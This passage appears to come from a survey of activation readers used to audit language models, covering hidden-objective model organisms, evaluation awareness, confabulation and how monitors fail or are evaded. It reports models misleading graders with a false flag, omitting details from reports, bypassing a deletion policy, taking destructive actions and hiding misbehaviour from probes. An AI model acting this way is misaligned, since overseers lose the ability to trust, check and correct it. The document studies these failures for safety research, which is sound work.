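In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test without that help. They trained a verbaliser and a sparse autoencoder on general text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the earlier test. It could always talk to the target, and in different runs it also had the verbaliser, the sparse autoencoder, a search of the training data, or some combination of these. At the end of each run, it submitted a report naming the root cause and the odd behaviours it had found.

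To succeed, a report had to establish that the target knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon; noticing the chocolate was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using instructions that two researchers had adjusted until its grades matched their own on 22 reports. They had also added a clause crediting evidence from the model's internals, which the 2025 instructions had undervalued. The clause was reasonable, but it and the change of auditor prevent a direct comparison between the new success rates and the 13% from 2025.

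Without any training data, agents with a verbaliser found the root cause 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the verbaliser over the answer, and found descriptions of this as an example of known reward-model biases. These descriptions were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Some mentioned the Oxford study, even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?"

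The verbaliser was less useful to agents that could search the right data. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, so the verbaliser did not help them and may have distracted them. Agents that could search the data from every stage did worse because they expected the cause to lie in the later stages and looked mainly there, but the verbaliser raised their success rate. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition.

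The verbaliser also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents listed, which an agent can find by talking to the target. It did help agents see how those behaviours were connected, which they could not learn from conversation.

The result depended on choosing the right layer. Earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network, so the researchers trained their verbaliser there. The output of a verbaliser for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases, but never the reward model. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the organism, so its weights held information about the Oxford study, and some of what it appeared to read from the activations may have come from those weights. This makes the experiment weaker evidence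 about what the activations contained, though it would not matter to an auditor who only needs a lead.

Even with these advantages, at least 85% of the runs failed to find something that the target clearly knew.

### Fifty-six models with other secrets

The best tool for finding one organism's secret may not be the best for finding others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours between them. One version subtly argues against AI regulation, and another gives Anthropic researchers only enthusiastic praise.

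Four models learned each behaviour, two from example conversations and two from synthetic documents. Each then received one of two kinds of training against confessing. Before that training, the models taught with documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those taught with conversations on about 9%. The stronger kind cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

An agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to 10 guesses and succeeded if one matched the hidden behaviour. An agent that could only talk to the target succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to more than 50%. They used another language model to write many varied prompts for the target and did not examine the target's internals.

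The model that praises Anthropic researchers behaves normally with everyone else, so an agent that never mentions Anthropic won't see the praise. When the tool had the model write messages as if it were the user, in some of them the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent exposed the behavior by sending these messages back to the model, which responded with effusive praise.

Activation oracles, the question-answering readers that Karvonen and colleagues developed, were the best of the tools that use a model's internals. They beat conversation alone on 8 of the 14 models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. For the model that opposes AI regulation, they raised the success rate from 0% to 88%. On other models, their answers were sometimes too general or unreliable to direct an investigation.

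Tools that read internals helped mainly with the easier targets. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on example conversations, whichever tool the agent used. Marks and colleagues' model organism had also learned about its biases from documents. The verbaliser's success with it may therefore be a poor guide to how well the tool works on models that acquire a bad aim in another way, for example because reinforcement learning rewarded it.

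When the researchers checked each tool's output on its own, it often contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour, but agents who had the tool did no better than agents without it. Some used the tool 5 or 10 times, then went back to ordinary conversation. Others followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and took it for an unimportant habit. A universal overseer is judged by what it reports, so an accurate reader is not enough if whoever interprets its output fails to recognise the evidence.

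Audits do better when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release auditing methods. They had trained three models to sabotage the company, but had not trained them to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models.

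### Russian answers to English questions

Auditors of models intended for public use have no known correct answers to compare with an activation reader's output, so they need an independent way to check it. In the pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with several interpretability methods, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoder features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used verbalisers, then tested the findings by other means.

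The clearest success was with the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered an English prompt in Russian. The user's mention of vodka did not seem to explain the mistake, because the verbaliser's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

The researchers then counted references to languages in the descriptions of five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The language of the eventual answer came up persistently, long before the model wrote anything in it, while other foreign languages hardly came up. If the verbaliser were just prone to mentioning languages, the others should have come up often too.

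The model seemed fixated on working out the user's "real" native language from very weak clues. The verbaliser's descriptions led the researchers to suspect that it had learned this from training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so they could confirm the fault without trusting the verbaliser.

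### A correct answer and an incorrect tool

Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one test, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user the answer was 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

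The transcript alone did not show whether the model had misread the tool's output, overruled it, or planned to deceive the user. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then returned to that answer. They mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point, rather than planned to hide it.

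They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was reading the problem. The model's answer drew on both this early result and the tool's output, but more strongly on the early result. The graph therefore supports the explanation of where 491 came from. It does not show whether the model was being deceptive when it left out the tool's answer. The evidence for that is still the verbaliser's text.

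### A false flag for the grader

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a more troubling case in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are named shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line at the top of its script that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The model's written output never mentioned a grader, but the descriptions of its activations referred to one and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

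The forbidden macro and the false flag are both visible in the script, so a careful reviewer could have caught the violation without a verbaliser. The verbaliser added evidence about why the flag was there. This matters because a model that tries to mislead its grader is much more worrying than one that copies a line of code out of habit.

To study this unstated reasoning more closely, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a much simpler task. A user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number when the formula was absent, but when it was present, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned both the reward and a suspicion that the request might be a test.

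The reconstructor, which turns descriptions back into activations, made it possible to test whether the model acted on what the descriptions said about the reward:

1. The researchers took descriptions from the token at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty".
2. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other.
3. They added this difference to the target's activation at that single token and let the target answer.

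The target now gave odd numbers more often than when the researchers added a random list of numbers. They had not added the word "odd" to the descriptions, so a general push towards a word in the edited text can't explain the change. In a similar experiment, they edited a description of the model planning to rhyme with "rabbit" so that it referred to a mouse, and the model's next line changed as intended about half the time.

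This is better evidence than a plausible description, because a false account of the model's reasoning would be unlikely to produce the predicted change in its behaviour. But small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour in the public version of Opus 4.6.

### Unstated beliefs about tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning gave no sign that it suspected a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario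 designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for such beliefs in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. For each transcript, they picked 50 tokens at random from the model's responses and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. Another language model judged whether each description referred to a test, and one positive judgement was enough to flag the transcript. This judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. The researchers separately checked for suspicion in what the model had written.

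They used ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic to estimate how often the method would flag a transcript that was not a test. It flagged 2 of 50, or 4%, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. Measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated any suspicion. Anthropic gives some of the individual rates:

| Transcripts | Share with measured awareness |
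|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 4% |
| Conversations on claude.ai that users had shared for training | under 1% |

The flag rate on the coding benchmark is well above any rate in ordinary use, and some descriptions of those transcripts named the benchmark. A flag rate just above 5% on an evaluation is less convincing, because 2 flags in 50 ordinary sessions would not be surprising if the true rate were 1% or 10%.

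The blackmail test was the only one in which the model said more than 5% of the time that it suspected it was being tested, and there the verbaliser detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens often missed the passage where the model voiced its suspicion. But the verbaliser's descriptions did not mention a test even at tokens right next to that passage, so the method can evidently miss a belief that the model has just written down.

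### Three ways to change the belief

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect this belief and checked whether the measured awareness moved in the expected direction.

The first comparison was between evaluations and ordinary use. As a harder check, the researchers included real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful requests or attempts to get around its safeguards, since such conversations can look like safety tests.

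In the second manipulation, the researchers altered the model's activations. They recorded the difference between its activations on a prompt that said it was in a test and on a matching prompt that did not. On six evaluations, measured awareness rose when they added this difference and fell when they subtracted it, even where the model never stated a suspicion. They also subtracted increasing amounts on nine alignment evaluations. On six of these, the model showed almost no awareness to begin with, and on the other three, both measured and stated awareness fell steadily.

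For the third, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four it was. Measured awareness was the same or lower for all 11, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

The changes to activations are the least informative of the three, because they insert the idea of a test directly into the activations that the verbaliser reads. They show that the verbaliser can detect the idea when it is present, but not that it was present before the change. The rewritten prompts avoid this problem, but a chemistry question with four lettered options looks like an exam, so the verbaliser might infer a test from the format when the target had not thought about one. The judge had instructions to ignore descriptions that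 mentioned only the format, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

An auditor could instead ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. This takes much less work, but the model might then connect clues it had not connected while answering, and a deceptive model could lie.

### Verbalisers in routine use

By June 2026, Anthropic was regularly using verbalisers in its assessments. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes monitoring in two stages. Probes, which need little compute, checked every transcript for dishonesty, evaluation awareness and other concerns during most of the later training. A Claude-based investigator, which needs more compute, could then examine a transcript more closely, mainly with a verbaliser.

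The engineers sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring revealed, but they never used the probes' scores directly as a reward. Doing so could have taught the model to hide the signs the probes detect. The card reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that it internally represents these actions as wrong while taking them. It also reports that the model's awareness of being graded increased during training.

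In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described a similar process. The investigator received transcripts that other monitoring systems had flagged, and looked for places where the model's activations contradicted its stated reasoning or contained information it had not expressed. Claude grouped the findings and people reviewed the results. The main groups included cases where the model's activations represented a task as graded, a destructive action as going beyond its instructions, or an invented fact as invented.

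In one example, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. The activation reader's descriptions at those tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. Opus 5's final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

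In another case, a policy stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database. The model considered handing the task back to the user, then used a workaround to delete the rows itself. The activation reader's descriptions from just before the deletion suggested that the model believed the user had approved it, but the user had not. If the model did believe this, it was acting on a false belief rather than knowingly defying the user, which is a different problem for its developers to fix.

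The descriptions also referred to "self-preservation" when the model wrote notes for its own later sessions. Anthropic did not consider this concerning in itself, because the phrase described the notes rather than a wish to survive. For all three examples, the verbaliser provides the only evidence about the model's internal reasoning, whereas the arithmetic case also had an attribution graph. The activations came from an earlier version of Opus 5 than the one Anthropic released. The investigator examined only flagged transcripts, so its findings cannot show how often such reasoning occurs in ordinary use, or what it would have found in transcripts that looked harmless.

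The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 before its release. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of one set of trials, but when asked directly, it could reliably tell the institute's tests from real use. The institute said it could not be confident that the good behaviour it observed would continue outside the tests, because a model might recognise a test and act on that without saying so. Activation readers are meant to solve this problem.

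## How far an activation reading can be trusted

A person deciding whether to stop or release a model may have to rely on a few sentences from an activation reader. For example, one description suggested that Claude Opus 5 believed the user had approved a deletion. This affects what its developers need to fix only if the description is correct. Activation readers produce confabulations, which are plausible but false statements that look just like the true ones.

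### How often descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by checking a verbaliser's claims about the target's input. They ran the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then split each description into separate claims and judged whether the document supported them. The claims were about themes (such as the records of the Joseon dynasty), entities (such as a historical figure called Jungjong) or details (such as a quotation). *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of those about entities and 24% of those about details.

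A monitor often needs details, because a general reading such as "the model is thinking about money" fits thousands of harmless conversations. "The model plans to move the money to a hidden account" would justify stopping the model, but verbalisers usually get such specific claims wrong. False details are also hard to spot because most of them fit the context. In one case, the verbaliser claimed that a passage on Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the royal annals of the Joseon dynasty, but the passage never mentioned them.

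When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser on the last ten tokens of each document, claims that appeared at several tokens were true more often than claims that appeared at only one. This is a reason to take the repeated references to Russian in the Opus 4.6 audit seriously. But repetition is only weak evidence that a claim is true, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and can lead the verbaliser to repeat a mistake. An auditor who ignored every claim that appeared only once would also miss thoughts that last for a single token.

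The reconstructor provides another weak check. On average, deleting a true claim from a description made the rebuilt activation worse than deleting a false one did, but the differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

With longer training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined. All these figures are for claims about the input text, which a judge can check. Nobody can check claims about the model's thinking in the same way, such as a claim that it suspects it is being tested, so the error rate for those claims is unknown.

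Readers that answer questions are also sensitive to how the questions are worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several and found that simple rewordings changed the readers' scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. For example, an auditor might ask "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or ask whether the assistant answered out of ethical concern. These readers can also invent explanations, as one did when it answered a question about a request to bypass electronic locks with an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers found such inventions harder to recognise than a verbaliser's, because the question gives the reader something to base a plausible story on. They had trained these readers on one narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

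### Good reconstructions from false text

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how false a verbaliser's text could be and still give good reconstructions. It compared two verbalisers for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model. One started in the usual way, from Claude's best guesses about what the model was processing. The other started from text Claude wrote under instructions to make every statement false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

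After reinforcement learning, the normal pair explained 70% of the variance in the activations, and the pair that started from falsehoods explained 68%. An AI judge found that 7.6% of the normal verbaliser's claims were true, compared with 0.7% of the other's. The normal verbaliser's figure had fallen from 21% at the start of reinforcement learning.

One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the document's last word correctly. A verbaliser trained only on the part of each summary about the last token explained 67% of the variance, so the rest of the summary added little. The false statements may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could learn.

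Training removed statements that carried no information. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the verbaliser stopped writing it within the first 100 of 780 training steps. A verbaliser is therefore unlikely to keep an irrelevant opinion from its warm start, but it can keep false statements that help the reconstructor. These verbalisers were much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so their error rates may not apply to larger models. However, despite the Opus 4.6 verbaliser's greater accuracy, its pair explained only 61% of the variance, which is more evidence that the reconstruction score does not measure truth.

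Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by changing one at a time to a false alternative, such as "guitar" to "violin". The test measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes:

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z′)

Here z is the description, z′ is the same description with claim c changed, and r is the similarity between the rebuilt and original activations, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers r by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, a claim is grounded if r falls from 0.84 to 0.76, but not if it falls only to 0.83.

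For a publicly available Qwen2.5-7B verbaliser, r was 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto also found that probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general subject. Many of the details may not have been in the activations, in which case the verbaliser was guessing them from the subject.

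### Looking for private codes

If an activation reading swapped "safe" and "dangerous" but the reconstructor could still decode it, the swap would be a private code. Dingeto looked for such codes in artificial stories and market scenes, where every fact was known, and found them in all five runs of standard training.

To confirm that these codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained alongside the verbaliser. Where there was a code, the share of claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still worked with the new reconstructor.

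Besides translating their verbalisers' descriptions into French, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them and shuffled their bullet points. If the descriptions contained a code that depended on exact wording or order, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction. They damaged it only slightly, and the damage didn't increase over training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences did much more damage, but shortening also removes ordinary information.

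This is good evidence against codes hidden in the order of the points or the choice between synonyms. It is weaker evidence against the kind of code Dingeto found, because a paraphrase of "safe" still means "safe", which the reconstructor can still decode as "dangerous". Replacing the reconstructor is a better test for these codes, and the descriptions in Anurin's experiment with real models only partly passed it.

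### Readings without a known answer

A more basic weakness of most published examples is that nobody knows what the model was actually thinking. A description of suspicion during a blackmail test sounds plausible, but language models are good at writing plausible text, so this is weak evidence that the description is accurate.

The verbaliser could also add its own reasoning to the description. Suppose an activation represents the question "12 × 17" but not the answer. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it could compute 204 and write that the target is thinking of 204. The reconstructor could learn to turn this description back into an activation that contains only the question, so the loss would be low even though the claim about the target was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer more than the activation contains, and that nobody can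 tell which part of an activation produced a given statement.

Another shortcut is text inversion, in which a reader reconstructs the target's input and bases its answer on that text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that recent studies found this problem severe and common in existing readers.

The best reply to this criticism comes from model organisms, because researchers know what they planted in them. One organism was exploiting reward-model biases and had learned to conceal it. A verbaliser helped auditors discover this, so at least some readings contain true information that the model would not give. But success with planted secrets does not show how often a reading is right about a thought that nobody planted.

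Researchers can also establish what influenced a model by changing its input. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested models with about a billion weights on the same question with and without a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020". If a model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present, it had relied on the hint. A monitor saw only the version with the hint and had to judge whether the model had relied on it. The hints were correct, so the monitor could not use wrong answers to detect that reliance.

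Some of these models wrote out their reasoning, and others passed lists of numbers from one reasoning step to the next without producing words. A probe on the activations at the answer was the most consistent monitor for both kinds. For the models with wordless reasoning, Ferreira and colleagues also translated the hidden steps into text and trained monitors to read it. These monitors matched the probe on mathematics but not on general-knowledge questions. The translation methods were simpler than a verbaliser and the models were small, but the results suggest that a probe may be the better monitor when engineers already know what to look for, and that a reader's success on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

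### Changing the description to change the behaviour

A description can be true of an activation and still not explain what the model does. For example, a model that has just processed text about blackmail will probably represent blackmail even if it isn't going to blackmail anyone. The edit tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check whether the information in a description affects the model's behaviour.

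In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". It usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the verbaliser mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then added Δ, the difference between the two reconstructed activations, to the target's activation at the line break:

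h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here h is the original activation, and α sets the strength of the change. If α is 0.5, the added list of numbers has half the activation's length, in the sense used earlier. At that strength or above, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the edit worked cleanly only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

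The researchers also replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently changed Claude Haiku 3.5's, using a verbaliser for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The Opus 4.6 verbaliser may therefore have read a layer that has only a small effect on the rhyme.

The rabbit test has another possible explanation. Adding activations for "mouse" could make any model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it was planning a rhyme. The test that changed "reward" to "penalty" avoids this problem because the edit did not mention odd numbers. The researchers averaged the difference over five descriptions and repeated the procedure ten times to reduce the effect of chance details in any one description. The model always answered with a number, so the edit had not simply confused it.

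The reward test is the strongest evidence so far that a description can identify something that influences the model, but it supports only the part of the description that the researchers edited. The same descriptions also mentioned a suspicion that the request was a test, and changing "reward" to "penalty" does not show whether that suspicion was real or made any difference. An auditor would need a separate edit for each important claim and a prediction of how the model's behaviour should change.

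### What the readings leave out

A verbaliser normally reads one layer, and auditors have enough compute to run it on only some of the tokens. Suppose a response has 4,000 tokens, and the model's activations represent a suspicion of being tested at only 40 of them. If auditors pick 50 tokens at random, there is a 60% chance that they will miss all 40. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one, they would need to pick about 300 tokens, and the descriptions would total about 150,000 tokens for that one response.

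More sampling would not have fixed the undercount in the blackmail test, because even readings from tokens beside the stated suspicion showed no sign of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using their measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A result of 20% does not mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

Some of what a model represents may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to say what the trigger is, even though other tools can detect it. Similarly, De Schamphelaere and colleagues' reader failed to name any of the three-digit codes that triggered modified models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a more successful test, which used simple probes on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. The best probes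 scored an activation from a triggered prompt higher than one from an ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time, although the researchers had built the probes without using the trigger or the bad behaviour.

The same survey describes the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the model's last layer, averages this over many prompts, and lists the tokens that the activation makes more likely. Because it is a fixed calculation, it is less likely than a verbaliser to produce a made-up explanation. But it lists single tokens, so a concept such as photoperiodism, plants' response to day length, may appear only as "photo". It also works best in the middle of a model, which in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is from about 38% to 92% of the way through.

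*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that Gurnee and colleagues' main results also held for Qwen3.6-27B. According to the review, the lens will probably be a useful but limited source of hypotheses in audits. Both the lens and a verbaliser could miss a thought that has no verbal form.

These gaps can make people too confident that a model is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no deception, when the deception could be in the other 70%. The survey recommends that teams state how much of the model they examined and which tools they used. A team using a verbaliser would report, for example, that none of 50 descriptions from one layer mentioned a test, rather than that the model did not suspect it was being tested.

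Even a much more thorough analysis can be incomplete. The survey gives the example of small networks that had learned the rules of certain algebraic operations. One team worked out how the networks did it, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found that both explanations had missed part of the answer.

### When most alarms are false

Monitoring a large number of transcripts creates another problem. Even a small error rate for each token adds up when a single alarm is enough to flag a transcript. As an illustration, suppose that 0.1% of token readings are false alarms and that the errors are independent. If a monitor reads 50 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean transcript is

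1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Now suppose that bad reasoning occurs in 1 of every 10,000 transcripts, and that the monitor catches 80% of these cases but also flags 4% of clean transcripts. These numbers are also only illustrative, although 4% is the share of ordinary coding sessions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method flagged for evaluation awareness. In a million transcripts, the results would be:

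| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning | 100 | 80 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 39,996 |

Only 80 of the 40,076 flags would be correct, or about 0.2%. An investigator would go through about 500 transcripts for each real case.

For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, an evaluator would have to test about 37,500 clean transcripts without a single false alarm. If the verbaliser wrote 50 descriptions of 500 tokens for each transcript, it would write more than 900 million tokens in total.

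The monitor could instead flag a transcript only if at least two of the 50 readings raise an alarm. If the errors are independent, this cuts the false-alarm rate from 4.9% to about 0.12%. But the errors probably aren't independent, because one misleading passage can affect many readings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method flagged two coding sessions, both about designing evaluations, so references to tests could easily have come up at several tokens. Requiring two alarms would also make the monitor miss more cases where bad reasoning appears only briefly.

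This matters less in an audit of a few suspicious transcripts, where bad reasoning is much more common. If 1 in 10 transcripts contains it, about 69% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. An activation reader can therefore be useful for investigating transcripts that other systems have flagged, even if it is a poor choice for searching every transcript.

### Training a model against its monitor

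Experiments have found that training a model to stop triggering a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor while it continues to misbehave. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point for cheating on a task and 0.6 for honest work, and engineers subtract 0.5 whenever a probe detects cheating. Detected cheating now earns 0.5, less than honest work, but undetected cheating still earns 1. Training changes both what the model does and how its activations represent what it does, so the model may learn to cheat in a way that the probe does not detect.

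Anthropic avoided this direct pressure by not using its probes' scores as a reward. But engineers who use a monitor to decide whether a problem is fixed still apply some pressure. Suppose each attempted fix has a 50% chance of removing the problem, a 10% chance of only hiding it from the monitor, and a 40% chance of doing nothing. If the engineers keep trying until the monitor stops flagging the problem, there is a 17% chance that it is only hidden. They would be more likely to notice this if they kept a second monitor that had no influence on training.

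A monitor can also stop working even when nobody trains the model against it. When Dingeto kept training a model, probes that had worked at the start did little better than chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still in the activations, but in a different form. A simple formula that converted the new activations to the old form restored the probes in all nine cases. Engineers who monitor a model during training therefore have to keep recalibrating the monitor.

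Dingeto tried to make a model easier to read by training its activations to be more like the ones its reader reconstructs. This erased information from the model. The model still predicted text as well as before, but even newly trained probes were worse at finding facts that probes could recover before this training. A reconstruction always leaves something out, and training the model to match it removed that information from the model too.

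### Training a model to be readable

Dingeto's alternative is to train the model to keep certain facts easy to find. The method, called RECAP, adds simple formulas, or heads, that try to read chosen facts from the model's activations. Training then minimises

L = L_text + w · L_heads

L_text measures how badly the model predicts text, L_heads measures how badly the heads identify the chosen facts, and w sets how much the heads matter. RECAP rewards the model when the heads identify the correct answer, which the engineers know from the training data, whereas training against a monitor rewards the model when the monitor detects nothing.

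In the artificial stories and market scenes, new probes could then recover all the chosen facts. New verbalisers described them correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. Dingeto next tried the method on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 64 chosen words. A new probe scored an activation from a text containing one of the words above one from a text without it at least 95% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for a model without this training. The training made the model slightly worse at predicting text, equivalent to giving each correct token about 1% less probability.

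But a new verbaliser for Pythia-160M stated the chosen facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. Dingeto therefore suggests using the probe to check the verbaliser's claims. In another experiment, an adversary rewrote descriptions to include lies while still scoring well on reconstruction. This removed about 87% of the drop in score that the lies normally cause. A probe on the RECAP model still ranked true claims above lies 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

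The heads' scores did not reliably show whether the method had worked. With 512 chosen words, most were absent from any given text, so the heads scored well by always predicting "absent", even though tests with new probes showed that nothing had become easier to read. Dingeto fixed this by giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present.

RECAP requires engineers to choose the facts in advance and know the correct answers during training. They can easily label whether a text contains the word "violin", but not whether a model is planning to deceive them, the same difficulty Christiano, Cotra and Xu faced with the SmartVault. The adversary in Dingeto's experiment could change only the descriptions, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a capable model might learn to hide information in its activations, for example by spreading it across many parts of the network.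 Dingeto's results do not show whether a probe would still work against such a model.
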